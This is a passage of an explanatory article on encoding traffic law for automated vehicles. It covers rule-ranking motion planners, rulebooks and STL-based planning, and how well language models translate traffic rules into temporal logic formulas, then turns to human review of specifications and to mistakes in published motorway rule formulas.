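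To find a route, the planner picks random positions and headings and connects neighbouring ones with curves that the car can drive. For each point, it stores the best known way to get there and the state of the rules on arrival. When a new point offers a better way to reach one of its neighbours, the planner reconnects that neighbour through the new point. Reyes Castro and colleagues prove that the result converges to the best route with probability one as the number of points grows.

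In the van example, suppose the ego vehicle drives at 10 m/s and the solid line becomes dotted 300 metres after the van.

| Route | Pavement | Solid line | Class 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Return directly after the van | 0 | 2 | 4 |
| Stay on the left until the line is dotted | 0 | 1 | 44 |

The planner chooses the second route because it crosses the solid line only once. This route puts the vehicle on the wrong side of the road for 34 seconds, but the planner ranks one more crossing as worse than any amount of wrong-way driving.

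The planner also handles the oncoming car badly. All obstacles in the simulations stood still, so the planner would treat a car 400 metres away as if it were parked there. If both vehicles drive at 10 m/s, they meet after 20 seconds, while the ego vehicle is still in the left lane. The ego vehicle cannot wait for the car to pass because its speed is constant in the model. The original plan therefore leads straight towards the car, although a vehicle that replans while driving would eventually notice it approaching.

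The solid-line formula, as printed, would by chance produce better driving. With shortened names it is

G(¬out ∨ back)

where *out* is a crossing of the solid line from right to left and *back* is the reverse. This forbids only leaving the right-hand lane, although the accompanying description of the automaton covers both directions. Under the printed formula the return is free, so both routes cost 1 in the second class, and the ego vehicle returns directly after the van.

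In one simulation, a car had to pass two obstacles. With only the pavement and direction rules, it returned to its lane between the obstacles. When Reyes Castro and colleagues added the rule on dotted lines, the car stayed on the left, which had a lower score (84.1) than returning (87.4). In a test with all four rules, the planner's first solution scored (0, 2, 48.1). With more computing time (about 300 seconds according to the paper's text, 120 according to a caption), it found one that scored (0, 1, 25.17). The researchers also ran the planner on a golf cart at the National University of Singapore. In that test, which left out the rule on solid lines, the cart overtook a stalled car at about 10 km/h and returned to its lane.

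### Rulebooks

*Liability, Ethics, and Culture-Aware Behavior Specification using Rulebooks* (Censi, Slutsky and colleagues, 2019), from the self-driving car company nuTonomy, generalized the idea. In a rulebook, a rule is any function that scores an outcome, with zero for full compliance and higher numbers for worse breaches. For a speed limit, the score could be the time spent above the limit multiplied by the largest amount by which the car exceeded it. An outcome includes the movements of all road users. No outcome is ruled out, so the planner always has a least bad option.

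The ranking may leave some pairs of rules unranked. Outcome x is at least as good as outcome y if, for every rule that x breaks more than y does, there is a higher-ranked rule that x breaks less. If two rules are unranked relative to each other, some pairs of outcomes can't be compared, and the planner may choose either outcome.

Censi and colleagues discuss a vehicle that cannot stop before an obstacle but could avoid it by crossing a double solid line. Avoiding collisions ranks above respecting the line, so the vehicle crosses. If the vehicle can stop in time, whether it crosses depends on a third rule, against letting an obstacle block its path.

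| Outcome | Collision | Blocked | Solid line |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wait behind the van | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Cross in front of the oncoming car | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Cross after the car has passed | 0 | 0 | 1 |

If avoiding collisions ranks highest, crossing in front of the oncoming car is the worst option. If getting past the van ranks above obeying the solid line, the best option is to cross after the car has passed. If that order is reversed, waiting is best, even after an hour. Neither order describes a driver who waits a minute to see whether the van moves before crossing, because a ranking doesn't specify how long a delay would justify crossing the line.

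In another example, Censi and colleagues simulated an unavoidable collision in left-hand traffic. The rulebook has separate rules for collisions that are the ego vehicle's fault and those that a third party causes. Two vehicles suddenly appeared about 12 metres ahead, one in each lane, moving towards the ego vehicle at 1.0 m/s. The ego vehicle was travelling at 9.5 m/s and could brake at no more than 3.5 m/s². When all collisions counted equally, it swerved into the opposite lane, where it had more room to slow down before the impact. When avoiding at-fault collisions had higher priority, it stayed in its lane and hit the vehicle that was driving the wrong way.

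By this calculation, the ego vehicle accepts a harder impact to avoid being at fault. Under the same ranking, it would hit a wrong-way driver at 50 km/h rather than scrape an oncoming car at walking pace. § 16 OWiG would hardly support that choice, because it requires weighing the interests at stake and the degree of danger to each. The distinction between at-fault and other collisions also helps little with the stopped van. A driver who goes too fast to stop behind a stationary vehicle is normally at fault for hitting it, so both collisions would fall under the same rule.

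nuTonomy's software used about 15 rules. For complete coverage of the rules in Massachusetts or Singapore, Censi and colleagues estimated that they would need about 200, in about a dozen priority groups.

### A trivial gain on a high rule

Lexicographic comparison is also too sensitive to small differences. *Lexicographic Minimum-Violation Motion Planning using Signal Temporal Logic* (Halder, Kiltz and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of two motions with violation scores of (3.005, 100) and (3.006, 2), where the first number is for the more important rule. The first motion ranks higher because its first score is 0.001 lower, although it breaks the less important rule 50 times as badly.

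One method expresses each rule in signal temporal logic (STL) and uses the size of a negative robustness as the penalty for breaking the rule. Robustness alone ignores how long a breach lasts, so the method adds a term for duration. It then divides the range of each rule's penalty into intervals and keeps only the interval's number, so penalties of 3.005 and 3.006 normally count as equal and the rule with lower priority decides.

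The whole numbers also simplify the calculation. In the running example, a broken-down vehicle is in the ego vehicle's lane. Avoiding a collision ranks first, with a maximum penalty of 1, making progress ranks second, with a maximum of 6, and staying in lane ranks third, with a maximum of 3.

| Motion | Collision | Progress | Lane | Combined cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Overtake and return | 0 | 1 | 1 | 5 |
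| Overtake without returning, slightly less progress | 0 | 1 | 2 | 6 |
| Overtake without returning, most progress | 0 | 1 | 3 | 7 |
| Stay in lane with little progress | 0 | 5 | 0 | 20 |
| Collide | 1 | 4 | 0 | 48 |

The combined penalty is 32 · collision + 4 · progress + lane. The lane penalty never exceeds 3, so one step of progress, worth 4, outweighs it. The progress and lane terms together never exceed 27, so a collision outweighs both. The planner can therefore minimize a single number and still follow the ranking. It simulates random variations of the steering and acceleration, moves towards those with lower penalties, and repeats this with smaller variations.

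The intervals do not remove the problem entirely, because two nearly equal costs can still fall on either side of a boundary. Full compliance also has an interval to itself, so the smallest breach of a higher-ranked rule outweighs the largest breach of a lower-ranked one. For their tests in realistic traffic, Halder and colleagues rank keeping a minimum distance from obstacles above staying in lane. If a car could pass a stopped van without leaving its lane, but would be one centimetre too close, under this ranking the planner should leave the lane to gain that centimetre. An extra interval that gives negligible breaches a cost of zero would prevent this, but someone would have to decide which breaches are negligible.

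The realistic tests use 12 ranked rules, and under these the planner handles the blocked lane differently than in the running example. Staying in lane ranks sixth, preserving the traffic flow tenth and keeping to the schedule last. The rule on traffic flow does not apply behind a slow vehicle in the same lane. If the lane is fully blocked, waiting therefore breaks only the lowest rule, and the planner waits for as long as the van is there. With the three rules of the running example, it would let the oncoming car pass and then overtake. Both rankings come from the same paper, and both look reasonable before they are tested on a case like this.

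Another difficulty is that each plan covers only three seconds. If the ego vehicle drives at 30 km/h and the oncoming car at 50 km/h, they approach each other by 67 metres in that time. An oncoming car 80 metres away would not collide with the ego vehicle within the plan, so with the running example's ranking the planner could pull out in front of it.

Halder and colleagues tested the planner on 1,750 scenarios from the CommonRoad collection. They compared it with the usual method, which optimizes the most important rule first, then the second without making the first worse, and so on. The usual method took 4.9 seconds on average and found no solution in 51.3% of the scenarios. The new planner took 0.38 seconds, and where both methods succeeded, their solutions were nearly identical in quality. In one busy intersection, the ego vehicle moved to the right to let an ambulance pass, although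 the ambulance rule as printed requires a shift to the left. It then returned to its lane and braked hard when another driver cut in.

Halder and colleagues intend their planner only for situations where the ordinary planner finds no motion that satisfies every rule. They want an operator or a verification program to approve each intentional breach, and the vehicle to perform a fail-safe manoeuvre if neither does. Approval by an operator would resemble the procedure in § 1e StVG, except that the statute requires the vehicle to reach its minimal-risk state first.

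### Relaxing rules without ranking them

Wu and Lyu do without a complete ranking because they want the trade-off to depend on the situation. They divide the STL rules into non-negotiable ones, which the vehicle must satisfy, and negotiable ones, which it may miss by some amount δ. Their planner works in two stages:

1. Find the motion with the smallest total of all the δ values.
2. Allow a slightly larger total, and search for motions that reduce the predicted risk to other road users.

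The risk to each road user is the probability of a collision times its severity times a factor for vulnerability. This factor is 0.91 for a pedestrian, 0.40 for a car and 0.30 for an ambulance. The second stage keeps only the "Pareto-optimal" motions, for which reducing the risk to one road user further would increase the risk to another. To find them, the planner minimizes one risk at a time while keeping the others below a series of limits.

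Wu and Lyu tested two situations but report no success rates or computing times. In the first, an ambulance approached from behind as a pedestrian stepped in front of the ego vehicle at an intersection, and parked cars left no room to pull over. The planner slowed the car and turned it gently left instead of stopping abruptly, which would have left it in the pedestrian's path with the ambulance close behind.

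In the second test, an out-of-control car approaches from behind while the ego vehicle waits at a red light. The first stage moved the ego vehicle just far enough into the emergency lane to minimize the total violation. The second stage made it accelerate and move further in, which broke the traffic rule more but lowered the risk of being hit. Minimizing violations alone would therefore have left the vehicle at greater risk. This planner comes closer than the rankings to the legal test of necessity because it compares the consequences of alternative actions.

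The first stage can still produce a dangerous result in the van example, because it adds up distances that measure different things. Suppose the ego vehicle has a goal 12 metres beyond the point where it would stop for the van. If it waits, it misses the goal by 12 metres, so the total is 12. If it passes the van, it goes up to 2 metres over the line. The rules also require it to stay 2 metres from both the van and the oncoming car, and since a distance cannot be less than zero, it can fall short of each requirement by at most 2 metres. The total for passing is therefore at most 6, even if the ego vehicle hits the oncoming car.

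The second stage does not correct this. Wu and Lyu let it exceed the smallest total by 4, to at most 10, which still rules out waiting. The vehicle can only look for the least harmful way of passing. Making the distance from other road users non-negotiable would solve the problem here, but in both of their tests the only non-negotiable rule is to stay within the drivable area. If this area ends at the kerb, the planner may go too close to a pedestrian but may never mount an empty pavement, which is one of the actions the Law Commissions asked about.

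Even without a ranking, someone has to decide which rules are negotiable, how much weight to give one metre of each, and how vulnerable to consider each type of road user. The planner also needs a way to choose among the Pareto-optimal motions. Wu and Lyu choose the one closest to what an ordinary controller would do, a criterion unrelated to the law.

### Who sets the ranking

Censi and colleagues argue that, after a public debate, national or global regulations should set the priorities that concern safety and liability, rather than leaving them to engineers. Manufacturers would set the other priorities.

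German law puts human life at the top of such a ranking. § 1e StVG requires driverless vehicles to have an accident-avoidance system designed to prevent and reduce harm. If harm to one legal interest or another is unavoidable, the system must consider their importance and give human life the highest priority. If it cannot avoid endangering human lives, it may not weigh them by personal characteristics. Wu and Lyu's risk formula gives pedestrians a higher weight than people in cars, and it is unclear whether this would count as weighing lives by a personal characteristic.

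The provision ranks legal interests, not traffic rules, so it does not settle whether a solid line matters more than a blocked road, or a safe distance more than a speed limit. The German table of fines covers many breaches, but it would make a poor ranking because it includes only regulatory offences and leaves serious injuries to criminal law. Harming someone through a lack of care costs €35 under the general rule, whereas the shortest following distances at 108 km/h cost €320, so a planner that ranked rules by their fines would prioritise keeping a safe distance over not harming someone.

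With rulebooks, a regulator could publish a short, incomplete ranking of rules, and manufacturers could rank the rules it leaves unranked or add new ones at the bottom. Censi and colleagues prove that if the original ranking places one outcome strictly above another, these changes never reverse that order. Adding a rule in the middle can reverse it, so a later change in the law could require a manufacturer to repeat its tests.

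A short statutory ranking, such as one that only put human life first, would still let one manufacturer's cars wait behind the van and another's cross the line after the oncoming car has passed. Under § 1e, the supervisors who approve or refuse such manoeuvres will have to make this choice case by case. If manufacturers recorded these decisions, and how long each vehicle waited before a person let it cross the line, regulators could compare the records with any ranking they proposed.

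## Translation by language models and the checking of formulas

Westhofen and colleagues needed more than 600 terms and a team of engineers, programmers and lawyers to formalize 111 German motorway rules. A manufacturer that sells cars in 30 countries would have to repeat much of this work for each national code and redo parts of it after every amendment. Since 2024, researchers have tried to speed up this work by using large language models to write the formulas.

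Training a model for this task normally takes thousands of legal sentences paired with correct formulas, and only people who know logic can write the formulas. *TR2MTL* (Manas, Zwicklbauer and Paschke, 2024) points out that the published rule sets are of little help because each formula combines several legal sources. The Munich formula for speed limits, for example, draws on five provisions of the StVO and a traffic sign, so no single sentence of the law corresponds to it.

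### TR2MTL: two examples and a list of predicates

TR2MTL avoids training by putting everything the model needs into the prompt. The prompt explains the MTL operators, lists the predicates the model may use, and gives two example traffic rules, each with its formula and the reasoning that leads to it. For a rule with three speed limits, the reasoning is that each limit becomes a predicate, the formula needs no implication arrow because the sentence contains no "if", and "always" goes in front because there are no exceptions. The model then translates a new rule in the same way five times, and TR2MTL keeps the most frequent answer. A parser checks that the answer is grammatical MTL.

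Manas and colleagues tested translation by language models on 50 rules, taken mainly from the StVO and the Vienna Convention. Before the test, they replaced vague phrases but kept most of the legal wording. § 3(1) StVO allows drivers to go only as fast as they can while keeping constant control of the vehicle, but the version in the test set only requires a speed below the maximum limit. A driver who slides off an icy road at 80 km/h where 100 is allowed breaks § 3(1) but not the replacement. The test therefore leaves out the hardest part of the translation, making vague phrases precise, because people had already done it.

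| Model | With reasoning steps | Without |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 72.91% | 43.75% |
| GPT-3.5-turbo | 66.66% | 39.58% |
| StarCoder | 50.00% | 12.50% |
| Falcon-7b | 37.50% | 12.50% |
| Bloomz | 22.91% | 10.41% |
| nl2ltl, an earlier translator, judged without time limits | – | 29.16% |

All these percentages fit a test of 48 rules, presumably the 50 minus the two in the prompt. GPT-4 would then have translated 35 rules correctly, only three more than GPT-3.5. The test used a March 2023 version of GPT-4, so newer models may do considerably better.

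GPT-4's formulas all followed the grammar of MTL. Most of its mistakes were wrong connectives, and the next most common were wrong predicates, such as *stop_in_front(ego)* instead of *in_front(ego, stop)*. A program can reject a predicate that isn't on its list, but a monitor will evaluate a formula with "and" in place of "or" without an error message. Legal wording makes this mistake easy. For example, a rule that applies "at roundabouts and crossroads" needs an "or", because no car is at both at once, and only the two GPT models used one.

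Manas and colleagues counted a translation as correct if it meant the same as the formula they had written. Some of their formulas are doubtful, and a model that reproduced one of these would still have scored a point. For example, one rule requires the ego vehicle to give way to pedestrians and cyclists at junctions unless traffic sign 205, the German give-way sign, indicates otherwise. The formula has ¬at_traffic_sign(ego, 205) in its premise, so the duty to give way does not apply at a give-way sign.

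One of the two examples in the prompt has a similar problem. A driver who wants to overtake must signal beforehand "for t seconds", and the formula is

G(overtake(ego,other) → P[0,t] turn_signal(ego))

In TR2MTL, P with an interval means "at some earlier step in the interval", so a single flash of the indicator satisfies the formula. To require signalling throughout the interval, the formula would need an operator that covers every step.

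### ReasonSTL: sentences written from formulas

Most of the work from 2025 and 2026 trains smaller models to translate into STL. Models trained only on examples still make basic errors. *RESTL* (2025) describes a trained version of Llama 3 that wrote "eventually" instead of "always" when translating a sentence in which a signal "remains" below a value. With this error, a rule that a car must remain behind the stop line would be satisfied if the car was behind it once. RESTL tries to reduce such errors with reinforcement learning, in which a model makes attempts and receives a score for each.

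Ye, Li and colleagues (2026), in *ReasonSTL*, used reinforcement learning on Qwen3-4B, a model small enough to run on a company's own computers. The model can call simple programs that convert units and durations or do arithmetic. A requirement to exceed 10,000 feet at 200 knots or more within half an hour, for instance, becomes

F[0,1800]((altitude > 3048.0) ∧ (speed ≥ 102.89))

in seconds, metres and metres per second. During training, a program compared each formula with a reference formula, branch by branch. Correct intermediate steps earned full credit only if the final formula was right and half credit otherwise, and steps after the first mistake earned nothing. This discouraged the model from producing plausible reasoning that led to a wrong formula. The main phase of training took about five days on eight graphics processors.

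The data came from STL-Bench, a set of 28,880 English and Chinese requirements that Ye and colleagues built. For each one, a template first produced a formula, and a language model then wrote a sentence to describe it. Every sentence therefore had an exact formula, which may not be true of sentences in traffic law. The set covers automated driving, but its scenarios concern functions such as emergency braking, lane keeping and parking, and Ye and colleagues list no statutes among its sources. They also had people write roughly 200 requirements without templates, but these are engineering requirements too.

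The table gives the share of correct formulas. In the automatic comparison, a formula had to match the reference. In the human check, people judged 100 formulas per language by their meaning.

| Model | Automatic, English | Automatic, Chinese | Human check, English | Human check, Chinese | Hand-written set |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ReasonSTL | 51% | 47% | 53% | 51% | 54% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 26% | 27% | 53% | 49% | 53% |
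| DeepSeek-V4 | 31% | 27% | 50% | 51% | 51% |
| GPT-5.4 | 22% | 19% | – | – | – |

ReasonSTL's large lead in the automatic comparison almost disappears in the human check. The automatic comparison rejects a formula that uses *rotational_speed* where the reference uses *rpm*, so part of what ReasonSTL learned was the test set's naming style. When people judged the formulas by meaning, all three models they checked got about half wrong, although the sentences contained no vague legal terms.

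Some reference formulas were also wrong. One requirement is that a robot arm stay within 5 centimetres of a target, but its reference formula allows only 5 millimetres in each direction, so a correct translation would have counted as a mistake.

ReasonSTL's own errors include misplaced brackets. In one example, the pitch of an antenna must stay under 1.2 degrees for 120 seconds and, if it exceeds 0.8 degrees, must fall below 0.5 degrees within 15 seconds. The reference formula and ReasonSTL's version are

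- G[0,120]((pitch < 1.2) ∧ (pitch > 0.8 → F[0,15](pitch < 0.5)))
- G[0,120](pitch < 1.2) ∧ (pitch > 0.8 → F[0,15](pitch < 0.5))

In the second formula, the scope of "always" ends too early, so a monitor checks the duty to recover only at the first moment. Esterle's first overtaking rule, from 2019, had the same weakness because its exception for congestion was outside the scope of "always".

Tests of translation into LTL are no closer to real law. The three datasets in *Verifiable Natural Language to Linear Temporal Logic Translation* (2025) contain sentences built from 43 templates. Earlier translators worked well on these datasets only if someone had already replaced the phrases in each sentence with the right predicates, and choosing predicates is a large part of the work of translating a traffic rule.

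A few projects start from legal texts. *Towards Lawful Autonomous Driving* (2026) derives driving requirements from traffic laws, and *Structured Four-Stage Legal Translation* (September 2026) guides a language model through four stages to translate a traffic rule into a Prolog program. According to the latter, no fully automated process yet turns the raw text of traffic rules into ready-to-use logic.

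### Can people spot a wrong specification?

Manas et al. and Ye et al. both describe their systems as drafting aids and want a person to review the result. Editing a draft takes less effort than starting from nothing, but the reviewer has to notice its errors.

*STL: Surprisingly Tricky Logic* (Siu, Leahy and Mann, 2023) reports a test of how well people check STL specifications. The researchers asked 62 adults to judge specifications for a simplified game of capture the flag on a grid. A specification was valid if at least one sequence of moves satisfied it and every such sequence won the game for the blue team. Each participant judged 30 cases, presented as formulas, indented English text or decision trees, and earned a small bonus for each correct answer.

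The participants were right in 45% of cases on average, with a standard deviation of 20 percentage points. Guessing at random among the three answers would have given 33%, and always answering "valid" would have given about 50%, because half of the specifications were valid.

Participants usually recognized valid specifications but wrongly accepted most of the ones that allowed the blue team to lose. The equivalent mistake for traffic rules is accepting a formula that permits unlawful driving. Checking the formula against recorded traffic seldom reveals this mistake either.

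The 13 participants who knew formal methods scored somewhat higher than the others, but they were just as confident when they were wrong as when they were right. Participants preferred the English text to the formulas but were no more accurate with it. Siu and colleagues also examined 25 papers that described formal specifications as easy for people to interpret, and found that none had tested that claim on anyone but its own authors.

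Hurley, Paleja and colleagues (2024), in *STL: Still Tricky Logic*, tried to improve people's performance with active learning, in which learners work through problems themselves. Accuracy was 65%, with a standard deviation of 15 points. Active learning does not explain the higher figure, because Hurley and colleagues found no significant difference between participants who had no active learning, those who had it, and those who also received feedback.

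Neither experiment involved traffic rules, and a lawyer who compares a formula with a paragraph of the StVO has an easier task than someone who has to imagine every possible sequence of moves. But the tendency to accept what is written is a problem for any process in which a person approves a language model's output.

Siu and colleagues suggest showing people several specifications and asking which is valid, or adding example runs to each one. They also reanalysed data from Greenman and colleagues, whose participants knew LTL and only had to decide whether a particular trace satisfied a formula. Those participants were more accurate, which supports the use of examples, although they too found violations harder to recognize. A reviewer of a traffic formula could look at short drives and decide which are lawful, and a program could compare those answers with the monitor's output.

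### Comparing two formal versions

Wan, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Semantic Consistency and Correctness Verification of Digital Traffic Rules*, want programs to do more of the checking. They designed a procedure for translating Chinese traffic rules into MTL and verified the translation with both model checking and equivalence checking, which determines whether two formal descriptions always give the same result. If either check fails, the program can usually produce an example of the failure, which is easier to judge than a formula.

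Wan and colleagues also used the rules in simulations to detect violations, and report that the rules are easy to integrate into simulators and driving systems. This does not show that the rules match the law, and the researchers say it is unresolved how to make sure that digital rules keep the original intent.

Equivalence checking needs two formal versions of a provision, and traffic law contains none. Two people, or two different language models, can produce them by translating the provision independently. If the versions are not equivalent, a solver can return a drive that one permits and the other forbids, and a lawyer can decide which is right. If both translators misread the provision in the same way, the check misses the error. TR2MTL's vote among five answers offers even less protection against shared errors, because all five come from the same model and prompt.

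### Three slips in print

People, like language models, make mistakes in formulas. The motorway rule sets of 2020, which specialists wrote and published after review, contain several. These mistakes matter more now that others build on the rule sets, as Manas and colleagues did when they created their test set.

**Unnecessary braking.** The rule by Maierhofer and colleagues is G(¬unnecessary_braking(x_ego, X_¬ego)). The printed definition of the predicate begins

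unnecessary_braking(x_k, X_¬k) ⇔ proj_a(x_k) < 0 ⇒ …

where proj_a(x_k) is the acceleration of vehicle k. Two cases of abrupt braking follow, one for a free lane and one for a lane with a vehicle ahead. An implication is true whenever its first half is false, so a car that isn't braking at all counts as braking unnecessarily. Here is a car in a free lane, where braking is abrupt below −2 m/s²:

| Step | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 |
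|---|---|---|---|---|
| acceleration (m/s²) | 0.5 | 0 | −1 | −4 |
| braking | no | no | yes | yes |
| abrupt | no | no | no | yes |
| unnecessary braking, with ⇒ as printed | yes | yes | no | yes |
| unnecessary braking, with ∧ instead | no | no | no | yes |

A driver could obey the printed rule only by braking gently at every step of the drive. Maierhofer and colleagues reported a compliance rate of almost 95%, which is hardly possible under this definition, so their program must have used a different one.

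The case for a free lane has a second fault, which the table leaves out. It puts the condition on hard braking in the same bracket as "there is no vehicle". Read strictly, the bracket means that no vehicle is ahead *while the car brakes hard*. This is true whenever the car brakes gently, so even gentle braking would count as unnecessary.

**Stopping.** Here the formula is better than the sentence that explains it. According to the sentence, stopping is forbidden if the ego vehicle is not in congestion *or* if the vehicle directly ahead is not standing. The formula is

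G(¬(in_congestion(x_ego, X_¬ego) ∨ exist_standing_leading_vehicle(x_ego, X_¬ego)) ⇒ ¬in_standstill(x_ego))

"Not (a or b)" means "not a and not b", so the formula forbids stopping only if *both* conditions are absent.

| In congestion | Standing vehicle ahead | Stopping, by the sentence | Stopping, by the formula |
|---|---|---|---|
| yes | yes | allowed | allowed |
| yes | no | forbidden | allowed |
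| no | yes | forbidden | allowed |
| no | no | forbidden | forbidden |

In the third row, a car comes up behind a single broken-down vehicle, and the sentence forbids the car to stop. The sentence differs in meaning from the formula, so a lawyer who approved the sentence would not have approved the formula.

**Passing on the right.** The ban by Esterle and colleagues has four exceptions, one of which, for built-up areas, doesn't apply on motorways. In print, the premise is

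¬div-lane⁽ⁱ⁾ ∧ ¬acc-lane⁽ⁱ⁾ ∧ ¬dense⁽ⁱ⁾ ∧ ¬built-up ∨ motorway⁽ⁱ⁾

where *i* is the vehicle being checked. The brackets around the last two terms are missing, which cancels every exception on motorways. The five predicates can be true or false in 32 combinations, and the printed premise gives the wrong answer in 14 of them. Restoring the brackets corrects all 14.

### What would have caught them

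Testing the formulas on a scene, querying a solver, and having a lawyer read them would each have caught some of these mistakes. To help the lawyer, a program can translate a formula back into English using fixed phrases, as in *End-to-End Abstraction-Based Control with LLM-Enhanced NL-to-LTL Translation* (2026), where G φ becomes "always φ holds".

| Slip | Test scene | Question to a solver | Lawyer reading a back-translation |
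|---|---|---|---|
| Unnecessary braking | A car at constant speed on an empty road | May a car ever accelerate? | Would notice it if the text includes the definition of the predicate |
| Stopping | None, because the formula handles these cases correctly | Do the sentence and the formula agree? | Would notice it by comparing the two texts |
| Passing on the right | A car passing on the right in dense motorway traffic | May a car on a motorway ever pass on the right? | Would notice it only if the layout shows the grouping |

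Test scenes take the least effort of the three. They require no knowledge of logic beyond what is needed to run the monitor, and a lawyer can supply the expected verdicts. But someone has to think of the right scenes. A set containing one lawful use of each exception would have exposed the missing bracket.

A solver can find errors in scenes nobody thought of, but what it finds depends on the question it is given. The usual consistency check tests whether any drive satisfies all the rules together. This is difficult for large sets of rules, and *A Tree-Shaped Tableau for Checking the Satisfiability of Signal Temporal Logic* (2025) calls doing it efficiently for STL an important open problem. The check would also have missed all three slips, because a car that slows down imperceptibly throughout a short drive can keep the braking rule as intended in its two cases, and a car that never passes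 on the right keeps the overtaking rule. The questions in the table instead test whether the formulas still allow something plainly lawful.

Translating a formula back into English makes it readable but can still leave it ambiguous. With fixed phrases, the premise on passing becomes "not in a diverging lane and not in an acceleration lane and not in dense traffic and not in a built-up area or on a motorway". This is as ambiguous as the formula looks to someone who doesn't know which connective binds first. An indented list would show that the premise holds if the car is on a motorway or if all four of the other conditions hold.

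The wording also hides how the predicates are defined. The stopping rule refers to the vehicle "directly" ahead, but its formula uses the predicate *exist_standing_leading_vehicle*, which is true if *any* vehicle ahead in the same lane is standing, even one 300 metres away with moving cars in between. A lawyer who read only the predicate's name would probably take it to mean the next car. The back-translation therefore has to include the definitions, which makes it much longer.

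The braking slip also shows that checking the monitor is not enough if people copy the formula from the paper. Researchers could generate the printed formula, its English version and the monitor from a single file, so that testing one would also test the other two.
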